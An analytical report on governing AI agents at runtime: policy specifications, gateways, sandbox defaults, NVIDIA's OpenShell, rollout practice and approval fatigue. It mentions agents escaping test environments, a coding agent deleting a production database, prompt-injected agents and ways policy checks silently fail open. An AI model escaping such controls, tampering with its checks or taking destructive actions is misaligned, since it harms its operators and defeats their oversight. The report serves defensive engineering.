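In Microsoft's worked example, which is close to the email company's problem, an agent may write to colleagues but not to outside recipients. The manifest attaches one policy, written in the policy language Rego, to `pre_tool_call`. It also specifies where in the snapshot the engine can find the tool's name and arguments, and lists `send_email` with the clearance "internal".

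A Python program loads this file and submits a snapshot in which the agent is about to email an outside address. The verdict is "deny". A Node.js program loads the same file, submits the same snapshot and gets the same verdict, so nobody has to rewrite the rule in JavaScript. This is useful for a company whose teams work in different languages, but it is modest evidence for a standard, because both programs call the same Rust engine and their verdicts were almost certain to match. It would be stronger evidence if another company built its own engine from the written specification and got matching verdicts. The example also doesn't test the adapters, since both programs request the verdict directly.

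Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* gives a complete policy for a similar agent. The policy denies any email to an address ending in `@example.net`, removes tracking codes from other messages and allows everything else. The tutorial then has the reader break the manifest by pointing it at a tool name that doesn't exist in the snapshot, which makes the engine fail closed and deny the call.

An engine that blocks actions when an error occurs can still allow an action the policy was meant to stop, because Rego normally treats a comparison it can't carry out as having no result, not as an error. If an email function accepted a list of recipients instead of a single address, the tutorial's test for `@example.net` would have no result, so the deny rule wouldn't apply and the default verdict of "allow" would let the message through. The email company would do better to deny everything by default and allow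 a message only when every recipient is on the supplier list.

### What the specification leaves to the host

ACS can't check whether a snapshot is accurate. The engine denies a call if the manifest points to a missing field, but it uses any value the host supplies, even a wrong one. The host could also leave out an earlier tool call or lose a confidentiality label, and the engine would then apply the policy correctly to inaccurate information.

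Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a test of a demonstration bank agent that was supposed to verify authorisation before it touched sensitive customers' records. Its developers had written a sound check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services, which were added later, never called it. The agent broke the rule on about six of 72 test prompts (8%). A stricter system prompt reduced the rate to 6%, and one Rego rule covering all the services reduced it to zero without blocking legitimate requests. Microsoft's own test was small and synthetic, but the fault it exposed is realistic, and a shared rule is a sensible way to fix it.

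The rule worked because every service labelled its records with a `risk_tier` field. If the field is missing, the published rule defaults to "standard" and lets the data through. A new service that omitted the label would therefore reopen the gap without triggering an error.

Microsoft also tested requests in which someone pressured the agent or claimed authority they didn't have. No field distinguishes these from honest requests, so the team added a classifier whose finding went into `annotations`. Across 120 test cases, the classifier and a stricter prompt each eliminated the violations, but the prompt raised the rate of mishandled legitimate requests from 27% to 47%, while the classifier left it unchanged. ACS made the classifier easy to plug in, but the quality of the verdict depended on the classifier.

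### How far support has spread

Beta version 0.3.1 of the ACS Python package has adapters for five frameworks: LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel. Microsoft also lists support for Microsoft Agent Framework and Rig, a Rust framework, bringing the total to seven. The toolkit's own adapters now call the same engine and could raise the total to about a dozen.

An adapter may support only some ways of using a framework. The ACS adapter for LangChain accepts only asynchronous calls, which let a program do other work while it waits, and blocks ordinary, batch and streaming calls. The adapter for the OpenAI Agents SDK allows only one of three ways to start an agent. Blocking the rest is safer than letting them run unchecked, but some teams will have to rewrite code to use ACS.

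The LangChain adapter for a whole chain of steps checks only the chain's input and output, so the developer has to wrap each tool separately to check tool calls. A team that missed this could load a correct rule about recipients that never runs.

Microsoft wrote these adapters itself. Its *Agent Control Specification* quotes supportive statements from eleven organisations, including CrewAI, IBM and KPMG, and some of the eleven took part in a private preview. This is a good sign of interest, but the reduction from 80 to 18 depends on competing safety tools also using the interface and on frameworks taking over their own connections. If Microsoft maintains every connection, there is still less work, but all of it depends on one company.

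Microsoft also labels the specification a public preview and warns that the interfaces and the manifest may change. The toolkit's version already differs from the launch version in its verdicts and approval settings, yet both are numbered 0.3.1-beta. A developer can't tell from that number whether a host will accept a "transform" verdict.

Microsoft's specification is easily confused with the Agent Control Standard, a separate project also abbreviated to ACS that launched six days earlier. Its coordinators work at Zenity, which sells agent security, and the project has since joined OWASP, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. Under the standard, platforms expose a common set of hooks through which a separate "guardian agent" can allow, deny or modify an action. The project does not supply a ready-made engine. Fogel (2026), writing for one of the founding contributors in *Standardizing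 the Control Plane for AI Agents*, adds that a simple product can implement only a small mandatory core.

Other projects use their own terms. Strands Agents, a framework from Amazon, uses the verdicts proceed, deny, guide, confirm and transform. "Confirm" is close to Microsoft's "escalate", but "guide" has no direct equivalent. *Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes another manifest. If ten tools and eight frameworks each had to support three shared interfaces, they would need 54 connections, which loses most of the saving from sharing one.

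### Policy languages and gateways

A company could also standardise only the language it writes its rules in. Several agent safety tools, including Microsoft's toolkit, accept rules written in Rego or Cedar. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general policy engine that many companies already use to control access to cloud systems. Amazon created Cedar for similar decisions. Security teams may already have staff who can write and test rules in these languages.

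Even when two gates use the same policy language, a rule written for one may not work in the other. One gate may store the recipient under `args.to` and the other under `parameters.recipient`. Rego and Cedar also don't specify when in an agent's work to run a check, what context to collect or how to stop the action. ACS adds these parts around the two languages, so it complements them more than it competes with them.

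The choice of policy language still affects the result. A Rego policy can return a verdict along with a reason and redacted text. Cedar's basic answer is only allow or deny, so a gate that uses it has to add "escalate" or "transform" by other means. Cedar denies by default, which suits a safety tool, but it also skips any rule that causes an error. If the skipped rule forbade the action, another rule may allow it. Checking the policy against a description of the expected data catches many such errors in advance.

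An MCP gateway avoids most of the adapter problem because it runs outside the agent's program and can serve both a LangChain agent in Python and a custom agent in Go. A change inside LangChain is unlikely to break the gateway. Traefik, which sells a gateway, expects companies to keep using many frameworks, and gateways will keep this advantage if it is right.

A gateway is also harder for a compromised agent to tamper with. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent guide, notes that the toolkit's checks run in Python middleware and that the project recommends separate containers for stronger isolation. If an agent runs its own code in the same process as the checks, that code might be able to alter them. A gateway on another machine doesn't have this weakness, as long as the network forces the agent's traffic through it.

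The drawback is that an MCP gateway can check only part of the agent's work. OWASP's *Supported hooks* lists eight moments when a check could run, including when a user's message arrives and when the agent stores a memory. Only two of them, a tool call and its result, appear in MCP traffic. If the email company's `send_email` is an ordinary function inside the agent's program, the call never reaches the gateway. Even when the call does reach it, the gateway may not receive the information that the agent has just read a confidential file.

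A proxy in front of the model instead receives the prompt and the model's response, including any requests to call local functions, so it could block the request to send the invoice email before the host acts on it. Microsoft provides an ACS connection for one such proxy, LiteLLM. To check a response before passing it on, the proxy has to hold the text until the model finishes, so users no longer see the answer appear word by word.

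AgentGuard, a tool by Luo and colleagues, combines a small adapter with a central server. They estimate that it requires adding about ten lines of code to each agent. The adapter sends every tool call to the server, which checks it against one set of policies and can take the session's earlier calls into account. This lets a security team change a rule for all its agents at once, and hosts don't each have to keep a full history. But each framework still needs an adapter, and every tool call must wait for a reply over the network. If the server goes down, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked.

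## How platforms and default settings decide whether a tool is used

An adapter helps only the teams that look for a safety tool. Before the email company's gate can stop a message, someone there has to hear about the gate, install it, connect it, write a rule and turn on enforcement. If, hypothetically, half the companies that reach each step complete it, only about 3% finish all five (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). This is why a platform's owner can often do more to get a tool used than the tool's makers can. If the cloud service that runs the email agent puts every new agent in a sandbox, its customers skip all five steps, even if they have never heard of sandboxes.

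A default is a setting that applies until someone changes it, and many people never do. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with fewer than half of those hired shortly before the change. Many also kept the company's default contribution rate, which few earlier employees had chosen. If people who use agents behave similarly, defaults will determine how many of them use a sandbox and how strict it is.

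Defaults suit sandboxes better than gates with company-specific rules. A cloud provider can stop agents from reading stored passwords, because few tasks require it, but it can't write the email company's list of suppliers. Users may turn off a strict default if it interrupts too much ordinary work.

### Open, partial and closed defaults

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026, including what each allows before the user configures anything. With an open default, the agent may do anything the user hasn't restricted. A partial default allows common actions but holds back dangerous ones. A closed default blocks anything the user hasn't allowed. Some products mix these defaults.

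| Product | Before the user changed anything, April 2026 | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | No sandbox | Open |
| Claude Code | Allowed common actions and asked about dangerous ones | Partial |
| Cursor | Edited files automatically but asked before running shell commands | Partial |
| Codex | Ran in a sandbox that let it change files in the project folder, without network access | Closed |
| Gemini CLI | Started in a restricted mode that asked before each action | Closed |
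| GitHub Copilot CLI | Required the user to trust each folder | Closed |
| OpenClaw | Denied actions at the level of the agent but allowed tools inside the sandbox | Mixed |

Any new release can change these settings. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people message through apps such as WhatsApp, has had a major update since the comparison. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that the version announced at the end of August has stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions and better handling of passwords and keys. These features don't necessarily make the default settings stricter, so a team should check the settings of the version it has installed.

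The labels "open" and "closed" are also somewhat imprecise. Codex counts as closed, but it runs commands without asking unless they would cross the boundary of its sandbox, so it could still ruin the project it is working on. Wang and colleagues list Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode, which skip approvals, as examples of open defaults, although they also report that neither product starts with its mode on. These modes are better described as easy ways to turn off a stricter default. A buyer comparing two products needs to know both how each one starts and how easily users can switch off its protection.

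Wang and colleagues trace every public incident in their collection to open defaults. This is weak evidence that open defaults cause incidents, since products that have them may also have more users or do riskier work. In their main example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. The example fits poorly because, elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the deletion to a sandbox whose settings let the agent write to production systems. Any product with a sandbox can have that fault, whether or not its defaults are labeled open. Still, accidents are probably more common when an agent has unrestricted access to the user's files.

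Defaults matter most for people who can't program. These users usually write an agent's rules in ordinary language, for example in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for Claude Code. Those rules work only if the model follows them. Rule engines and operating-system controls are more reliable, but Wang and colleagues found that setting them up generally takes a developer or an administrator. Everyone else depends on the vendor to switch these controls on by default.

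### How approvals loosen a closed default

Employees can gradually loosen a closed default by approving individual requests. Suppose the email agent asks to read the folder of old invoices, and an employee clicks "always allow" because the task requires it. A week later, the agent asks to send an attachment to a supplier, and the employee clicks "always allow" again. Each approval was sensible at the time, but together they let the agent send any invoice to anyone without asking, which is what the attacker with the white text needs.

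In most of the products with adjustable limits, permissions grow easily during a session but rarely shrink. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep, and conclude that even closed systems "drift toward open as the session accrues approvals". Cursor's administrator controls and OpenClaw's configuration let permissions be narrowed, and a Claude Code user can edit the settings file, but people seldom go back to remove a permission. None of the 21 products showed users how far their approvals had widened the agent's access over a session. Manus, a general-purpose agent, avoids the problem by running in an isolated virtual machine whose boundary stays fixed for the session.

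Wang and colleagues inferred the drift from how the products work, using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. They had no records of what users clicked, so how far and how quickly a typical user's permissions spread is unknown. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, because a product that saves every approval and never prompts for it again can only become more permissive.

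Vendors could slow the drift by letting users see and revoke their standing approvals. They could also prompt users less often, since people who face constant prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. A research prototype called RTBAS requests approval only for actions it flags as risky. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by about 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

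Wang and colleagues compare this with browser warnings about insecure connections, which most users once clicked through. Designers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues tested a redesigned warning for Google's Chrome browser. More people turned back from risky sites, although the redesign failed in its aim of making the warning easy to understand. This precedent is encouraging for agents because it suggests that a well-designed default can protect people who don't understand the danger.

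### What the makers of agents document

Business software often leaves these choices to the customer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that met three sets of criteria:

- **Agency:** The product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks.
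- **Impact:** It needed substantial public interest, such as 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety commitments.
- **Practicality:** It had to be publicly available, suitable for general use and usable without software engineering skills.

The final list has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 enterprise products, which companies use to automate work such as sales and customer support.

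Only nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and most of those were developer tools or browser agents. Staufer and colleagues also found nine agents with no documented guardrails, a term they use broadly enough to include limits on tools. Seven of the 13 enterprise products had documented guardrails that customers could set up, but no documented sandboxing. Customers of those seven who never open the settings page may have very little protection.

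HubSpot and its customers share responsibility for the safety of agents built with Breeze, HubSpot's product for building agents that work with customer records. By default, the agents that customers create need human approval for their actions. But customers can change that setting, and agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can work without approval. HubSpot also protects the model with Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools, so customers get that protection without finding or installing it themselves. HubSpot leaves customers to set the limits specific to each agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of the agents, and that customers can't inspect how the model works.

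The Index measures documentation more than behaviour. Staufer and colleagues read public material and tried demos where they could, but they didn't test whether any safety feature worked. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 products' developers sent substantive comments. Some agents may have sandboxes that their makers never described. Others may have a documented sandbox that is off by default or contains a bug. So readers can't tell from the figure of nine in 30 what share of agents run in a sandbox.

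It also isn't directly comparable with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who found some way of limiting an agent's reach in 16 of their 21 products. Their category includes simple lists of permitted tools, and their sample includes specialised coding agents and frameworks that the Index leaves out. Both studies still describe a market in which many controls are optional. The Index is also useful to buyers, since a company that can't find out whether an agent has a sandbox would be unwise to assume it does.

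### OpenShell and limits outside the agent

NVIDIA is trying to get its open-source sandbox, OpenShell, into many platforms at once. It released the sandbox under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2026. According to *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026), OpenShell came as part of NemoClaw, a package that also contains NVIDIA's own models and that OpenClaw users could install with one command.

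OpenShell enforces its limits outside the agent's own process. The agent runs inside a closed environment, and the software that checks its requests runs elsewhere, out of reach of code that the agent writes. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the product page, describes four parts:

1. **The sandbox** holds the agent. The kernel, the core of the operating system, limits the files and networks that the agent can reach. The same limits apply to any program that the agent writes or starts.
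2. **The supervisor** checks each request that leaves the sandbox against the policy. For some kinds of traffic, including MCP, it can allow the agent to read from a service but not write to it.
3. **The gateway** manages many sandboxes and their policies from one place. Its job is broader than that of an MCP gateway, which handles only tool traffic.
4. **The policy prover** uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within a boundary that the operator has defined. If it doesn't, the prover gives an example of an action that would cross the line.

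With a suitable policy, the email agent could search the company's mailbox while the supervisor blocked every attempt to send a message. The supervisor also keeps the real password outside the sandbox and inserts it only after a request passes the checks, so a hijacked agent has no real password to steal. The prover could help with scope creep, because an administrator could test a new permission before granting it. But it can only check permissions that someone has described to it, and it can't determine whether the operator set the right limits.

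Ashley considers it most significant that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex can run inside OpenShell without changes to their code. This avoids much of the work of writing adapters and lets a company restrict an agent without its maker's cooperation. But like an MCP gateway, the supervisor has little information about why the agent makes a request.

NVIDIA describes a joint design with the business software company SAP in which OpenShell controls whether an agent's action can run safely, and SAP's Joule Studio runtime determines whether the action should happen at all. The runtime is part of the platform on which SAP's customers build agents, so it is better placed than OpenShell to apply a company's business rules.

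### Announced, integrated and on by default

OpenShell denies access by default until a policy grants it, but this protects only users whose agents run inside it. The platform's default affects ordinary users more, and press releases rarely make clear what that default is. A company may be an *announced partner*, which means only that it has said it will work with NVIDIA. The tool is *integrated* once the company's product contains working code that uses it, although customers may still have to turn it on. It is *on by default* when new agents run inside it unless someone opts out.

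In June, NVIDIA (2026) described its work with five large software companies. The last column of the table gives the strongest claims that NVIDIA's wording supports.

| Company | Product | NVIDIA's wording, June 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Ubuntu, a version of Linux | "will integrate" | Announced |
| Microsoft | Windows | "are partnering" | Announced |
| Red Hat | Red Hat AI | "is integrating" | Integration under way |
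| SAP | Joule Studio runtime | "is embedding" | Integration under way |
| ServiceNow | Project Arc, a desktop agent | "secured" | Integrated |

NVIDIA didn't describe OpenShell as on by default in any of them. ServiceNow came closest, because it has already secured an agent with OpenShell. That agent may run in OpenShell for every customer, but it's unclear from the announcement whether customers can switch OpenShell off. OpenShell was still an early preview at the time, and NVIDIA warned that many of the products and features in the announcement would be available on a "when-and-if-available basis".

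The differences between the rows matter because these companies could reach very different numbers of people. If Canonical only adds OpenShell to Ubuntu's optional packages, users still have to know they want it. If Microsoft made OpenShell the default place for agents to run on Windows, it would reach people who had never read about agent security. In June, NVIDIA and Microsoft said they were building on new Windows features for identifying and containing agents, which could make such a default possible, but they didn't promise one.

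Some of the announcements seem to have real engineering behind them. Red Hat contributes to OpenShell's public code, and SAP's engineers have worked on identity checks, auditing and making the runtime harder to attack. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, was already using OpenShell to secure an agent that designs and tests chips. This is evidence of use, but it comes from a close business partner of NVIDIA, which was the agent's first customer.

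### The Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after agents from several AI companies had escaped from test environments. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, a separate watchdog that monitors agents and can quarantine any that move outside their limits. Gibson (2026) reported in *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* that OpenShell was by then broadly available.

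Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit that handles a server's network traffic separately from the main processor. In NVIDIA's design for its own server systems, this unit is on the only path between the agent's machine and the model, so an agent that took over the main processor would still have to send its requests through Sentry. OpenShell can't provide this protection alone, because a flaw in the operating system could let an agent escape from a sandbox.

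NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform with web browsers, which became safer when their makers isolated each page from the rest of the computer. The comparison works well for the technology, but isolation for agents is not yet automatic. People who install a browser get it without choosing a security product or writing a policy.

NVIDIA said more than 100 organisations were already using the platform. Maxwell (2026), in *Nvidia Launches Open-Source Platform Aimed at Keeping AI Agents From Hacking*, names Microsoft, Perplexity, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase among them. The number is hard to interpret because a bank that tried OpenShell on one laptop could count the same as a software company that runs all its agents in it.

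Most of the organisations in the September count can't have been using the whole platform either, because NVIDIA doesn't plan to make Sentry available until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026). Those without early access to Sentry were using OpenShell or other parts of the system.

On 1 December, NVIDIA published a list of American technology companies that had "adopted" OpenShell, including IBM, Databricks, Palantir, ServiceNow, CrowdStrike and Perplexity. CrowdStrike, a security company, had said in October that it had started connecting one of its products to OpenShell, but the list doesn't show whether it had finished by December. Perplexity already runs its agent product, Computer, in its own sandbox, SPACE, so it could be using OpenShell for other agents or alongside SPACE. The list also doesn't show which of a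 company's agents run in OpenShell or whether the policy blocks anything.

### Hardware, rivals and control

The main objection to the platform is that it could tie agent safety to NVIDIA's hardware. A company that wants the full design has to buy NVIDIA's equipment, because Sentry requires a BlueField-4 unit. NVIDIA also promotes its own Vera processor as the best place to run OpenShell. There is a good technical reason to put the watchdog on separate hardware, but that hardware wouldn't have to come from NVIDIA.

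NVIDIA's reply, as Gibson reports it, is that OpenShell "can also be extended" to other companies' processors, such as Intel's and Arm's. That might require extra work. More importantly, the reply covers only OpenShell. A company with Intel processors and no BlueField unit could use the sandbox and supervisor, but not Sentry as NVIDIA has designed it.

For the same reason, the platform's name is somewhat misleading, and Maxwell describes the platform as only partly open source. Anyone may inspect and change OpenShell's code, but they can't reproduce the whole system from it alone. The open part is still valuable because it can run unmodified agents and enforce a policy without Sentry.

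Several large companies have not signed on. Maxwell names AMD, Google, OpenAI and Meta, and links their absence to the competing chips they are reportedly developing. Maxwell also lists Intel, but names it as a partner earlier in the same article, so its position is unclear. Companies that stay out can still protect their agents in other ways. Google offers Agent Sandbox on its Kubernetes service, and OpenAI's Codex has its own sandbox.

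OpenAI's absence is a smaller obstacle to a shared default than Google's, because customers can run Codex inside OpenShell without OpenAI's help. Google controls a major cloud service and the Android operating system, and a customer can't change what those platforms switch on for everyone else. Anthropic is working with NVIDIA to connect its cloud-managed agents to OpenShell, but there is no public commitment to make OpenShell the default.

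There is also little independent evidence of how well the platform works. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, said it might have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July, but acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this. In March, Ashley had said that businesses still needed to see outside security audits and working deployments in regulated industries. JPMorgan Chase's listing as a user is some evidence of such a deployment, but less than a published account of it would be.

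Ashley, whose firm works for many technology companies, including some named in the analysis, was enthusiastic about OpenShell's design but raised the question of whether NVIDIA would control the boundary around its competitors' agents, as well as its own, if businesses made OpenShell their standard environment for agents. The Apache licence limits that power, because others could continue the code under a new name. *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* (Kelly, 2026) reports that NVIDIA went further in November and donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes. The donation should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to contribute to OpenShell and include it in their own platforms, but Sentry still depends on BlueField hardware.

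## How a team puts a tool into use and keeps it switched on

Whatever safety features a platform provides, the email company's staff still have to list their agents, choose which actions to check, write a policy, run it in log-only mode, tune it, enforce it, make someone responsible for it and review it when something changes. A team can get stuck at any of these steps.

### Finding the agents and choosing what to check

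The list should say who runs each agent and which tools, files and passwords it can reach. The usual obstacle is that employees install agents without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that searches staff computers for such agents. The program doesn't block them, because its designers expect that blocking agents before a company knows who uses them would push people towards less visible channels. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff, offers some support for this worry. One participant described employees who forwarded company data to private email accounts to use ChatGPT. The program misses agents that run entirely in the cloud, so the company also has to check its network and cloud accounts.

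PayPal sends its language-model traffic through a single gateway, which makes use easier to track. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway keeps the model vendors' keys and gives each developer or application only an internal credential, so PayPal can tell which one made a request. The gateway uses two open-source programs, Envoy to handle traffic and Open Policy Agent to make decisions. By September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers, controlling which models they could use and how much they could spend. A companion system controls tools, so a list drawn from the gateway alone would omit much of what an agent can do.

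The team next chooses which actions to check. It may never finish if it tries to cover everything, so a sensible start is actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside the company. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions, 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 62% would never give it sensitive data. These answers reflect preferences rather than measured danger, and the company also has to consider permissions in combination.

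### Writing the policy

The person who knows a rule often can't write it in a policy language such as Rego. An accountant who knows which suppliers are genuine may need an engineer to write the rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a library of templates, such as "require approval before this type of action", so that a compliance officer can choose one and fill in the details.

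A team that tests its rules one at a time would miss that rules that seem reasonable separately can stop too much work together. In that paper's model, each policy gives a step a score between 0 and 1, and the combined score is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with one factor for each policy that applies. If five policies each score a step at 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, which may be high enough to block the step.

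A rule can also be too narrow. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker split a large payment into small ones. The attack always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and always failed when it had one.

In *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents*, a post on a Microsoft blog, mosiddi (2026) warns that a typing error in a policy file can silently disable every rule that denies an action. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can check the file's format when a developer commits a change, and can also run the policy on a sample call to show the verdict. A correctly formatted file can still contain the wrong address, so the email company should keep a few sample calls to test, including one that the policy must refuse.

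### From log-only mode to blocking

Log-only mode shows how a policy would affect real work before it is switched on. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this mode in AgentCore, Amazon's commercial service for running agents. AgentCore evaluates every request against both active and log-only policies, but only the active ones affect the result. It counts the requests on which a log-only policy would have changed the decision. AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of real traffic. If the count stays at zero, switching the policy on shouldn't block current work.

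A count of zero doesn't show that the policy would stop an attack, because there may have been no attacks or the rule may be faulty. The team should also test the policy by making a forbidden call. AgentCore has separate settings for each policy and for the whole policy engine. If the engine is in log-only mode, even a policy marked "active" blocks nothing.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes similar trouble with a checker in a small production system. The checker looks for internal errors that an agent has turned into plausible but false text. Its first log-only run in production exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed before the checker could affect anything. At another point in development, the code meant to connect the checker in enforcing mode silently did nothing. Once the checker was enforcing, it raised no alerts in 12 days, and Wu reported its precision as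 "undefined", as promised in advance, instead of calling the result a success. This is one person's system, and the checker examines content instead of controlling actions, but a team installing a gate could easily run into the same problems.

A team can stay in log-only mode indefinitely, because the person who turns on blocking may be blamed for the first genuine payment the tool stops. Wu's remedy was to write down the conditions for enforcement before looking at the log data. The email company might require two weeks of traffic, no more than two wrongly flagged messages a day and a successful test with a forbidden call.

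Microsoft's toolkit phases in its checks on developers' code on a fixed schedule. In mosiddi's four-week plan, the checks only warn in the first week, block invalid policy files in the second and block all violations in the third. In the fourth, the team removes the option to go back to warnings. Fixed dates prevent endless delay, but they can also make a team enforce a rule that isn't ready.

PayPal decides when to enforce a policy separately from when to release it, and can try the policy on selected groups first. New spending limits start in log-only mode, so a faulty one can't cut off AI tools across the company. AgentCore also lets an administrator return an active policy to log-only mode without deleting it. This makes the first attempt at enforcement less risky, but someone should set a date for turning enforcement back on.

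### Why most alerts can be false

Tuning matters because harmful calls are rare. Suppose the company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A tool catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The tool raises about 109 alerts, and only 9 of them (8%) are real. Most are false because the 1% error rate applies to almost a thousand times as many calls as the 90% detection rate does.

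The table shows how this changes with a better tool or a narrower rule. The last two rows apply if 500 of the calls send something outside the company and all ten harmful calls are among them.

| Tool or rule | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches every harmful call | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
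| Checks only the 500 outgoing calls | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| Checks the 500 calls but wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 25 | 27% |

Catching every harmful call barely changes the share of alerts that are real. The narrower rule helps much more, because it excludes 9,500 calls that could only have produced false alarms. But if three of the ten harmful calls delete files instead of sending them, a rule about outgoing messages will miss all three, and the company would need a second narrow rule for deletions. The error rate may also rise when a tool examines only risky calls, because ordinary outgoing messages look more like attacks than a calendar search does.

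Published error rates can look much worse than 1%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks from AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. These rates are per run, and a run can contain many calls. If errors were independent, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of calls would flag about 18% of harmless 20-call runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). Buyers therefore need to know whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per call or per run.

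Some tools return a score, and the team chooses the threshold for blocking. AWS suggests starting with a plausible threshold in log-only mode, then having people label a sample of requests that scored high, low and in between. Labelling often takes time from someone who knows the business, such as the accountant, and a team may not have planned for that. An exact rule that allows only listed recipients has no threshold to tune. If it flags a genuine supplier, the supplier is probably missing from the list.

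### When people approve without reading

If the gate sent all 109 alerts to one person over an eight-hour day, that person would get a question roughly every four and a half minutes, and the answer would nearly always be yes.

The habit of approving prompts without reading them is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

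Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others. Still, the gap is large enough that a company shouldn't count on a tired employee to catch a dangerous command.

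People describe themselves as more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic found that users bypassed permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions.

Reading an approval prompt doesn't help if the prompt doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command like this one.

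Approval prompts work better when they are rare and clear. "Send 14 invoices to an address that isn't on the supplier list?" is easier to judge than a function name and its arguments. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents completed all 97 harmless test tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated users gave the approvals, so the test doesn't show whether people would read the prompts.

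Letting users write standing rules has limits. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' rules stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model, partly because participants set most of their rules to "ask". Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue, and saving it loosens a restrictive default.

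### Do safety checks make agents less useful?

Managers may resist enforcement because an agent that can't take an action may not finish its task. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested this objection using symbolic guardrails, which are rules that ordinary code enforces without a model's judgement. Many of them check tool calls, like the gates described earlier.

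Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, of agent security and safety. They found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining the term. Only seven benchmarks had rules precise enough to verify. A company that tells its agent to "be careful with invoices" has the same problem, because code can't enforce a rule that nobody has stated clearly.

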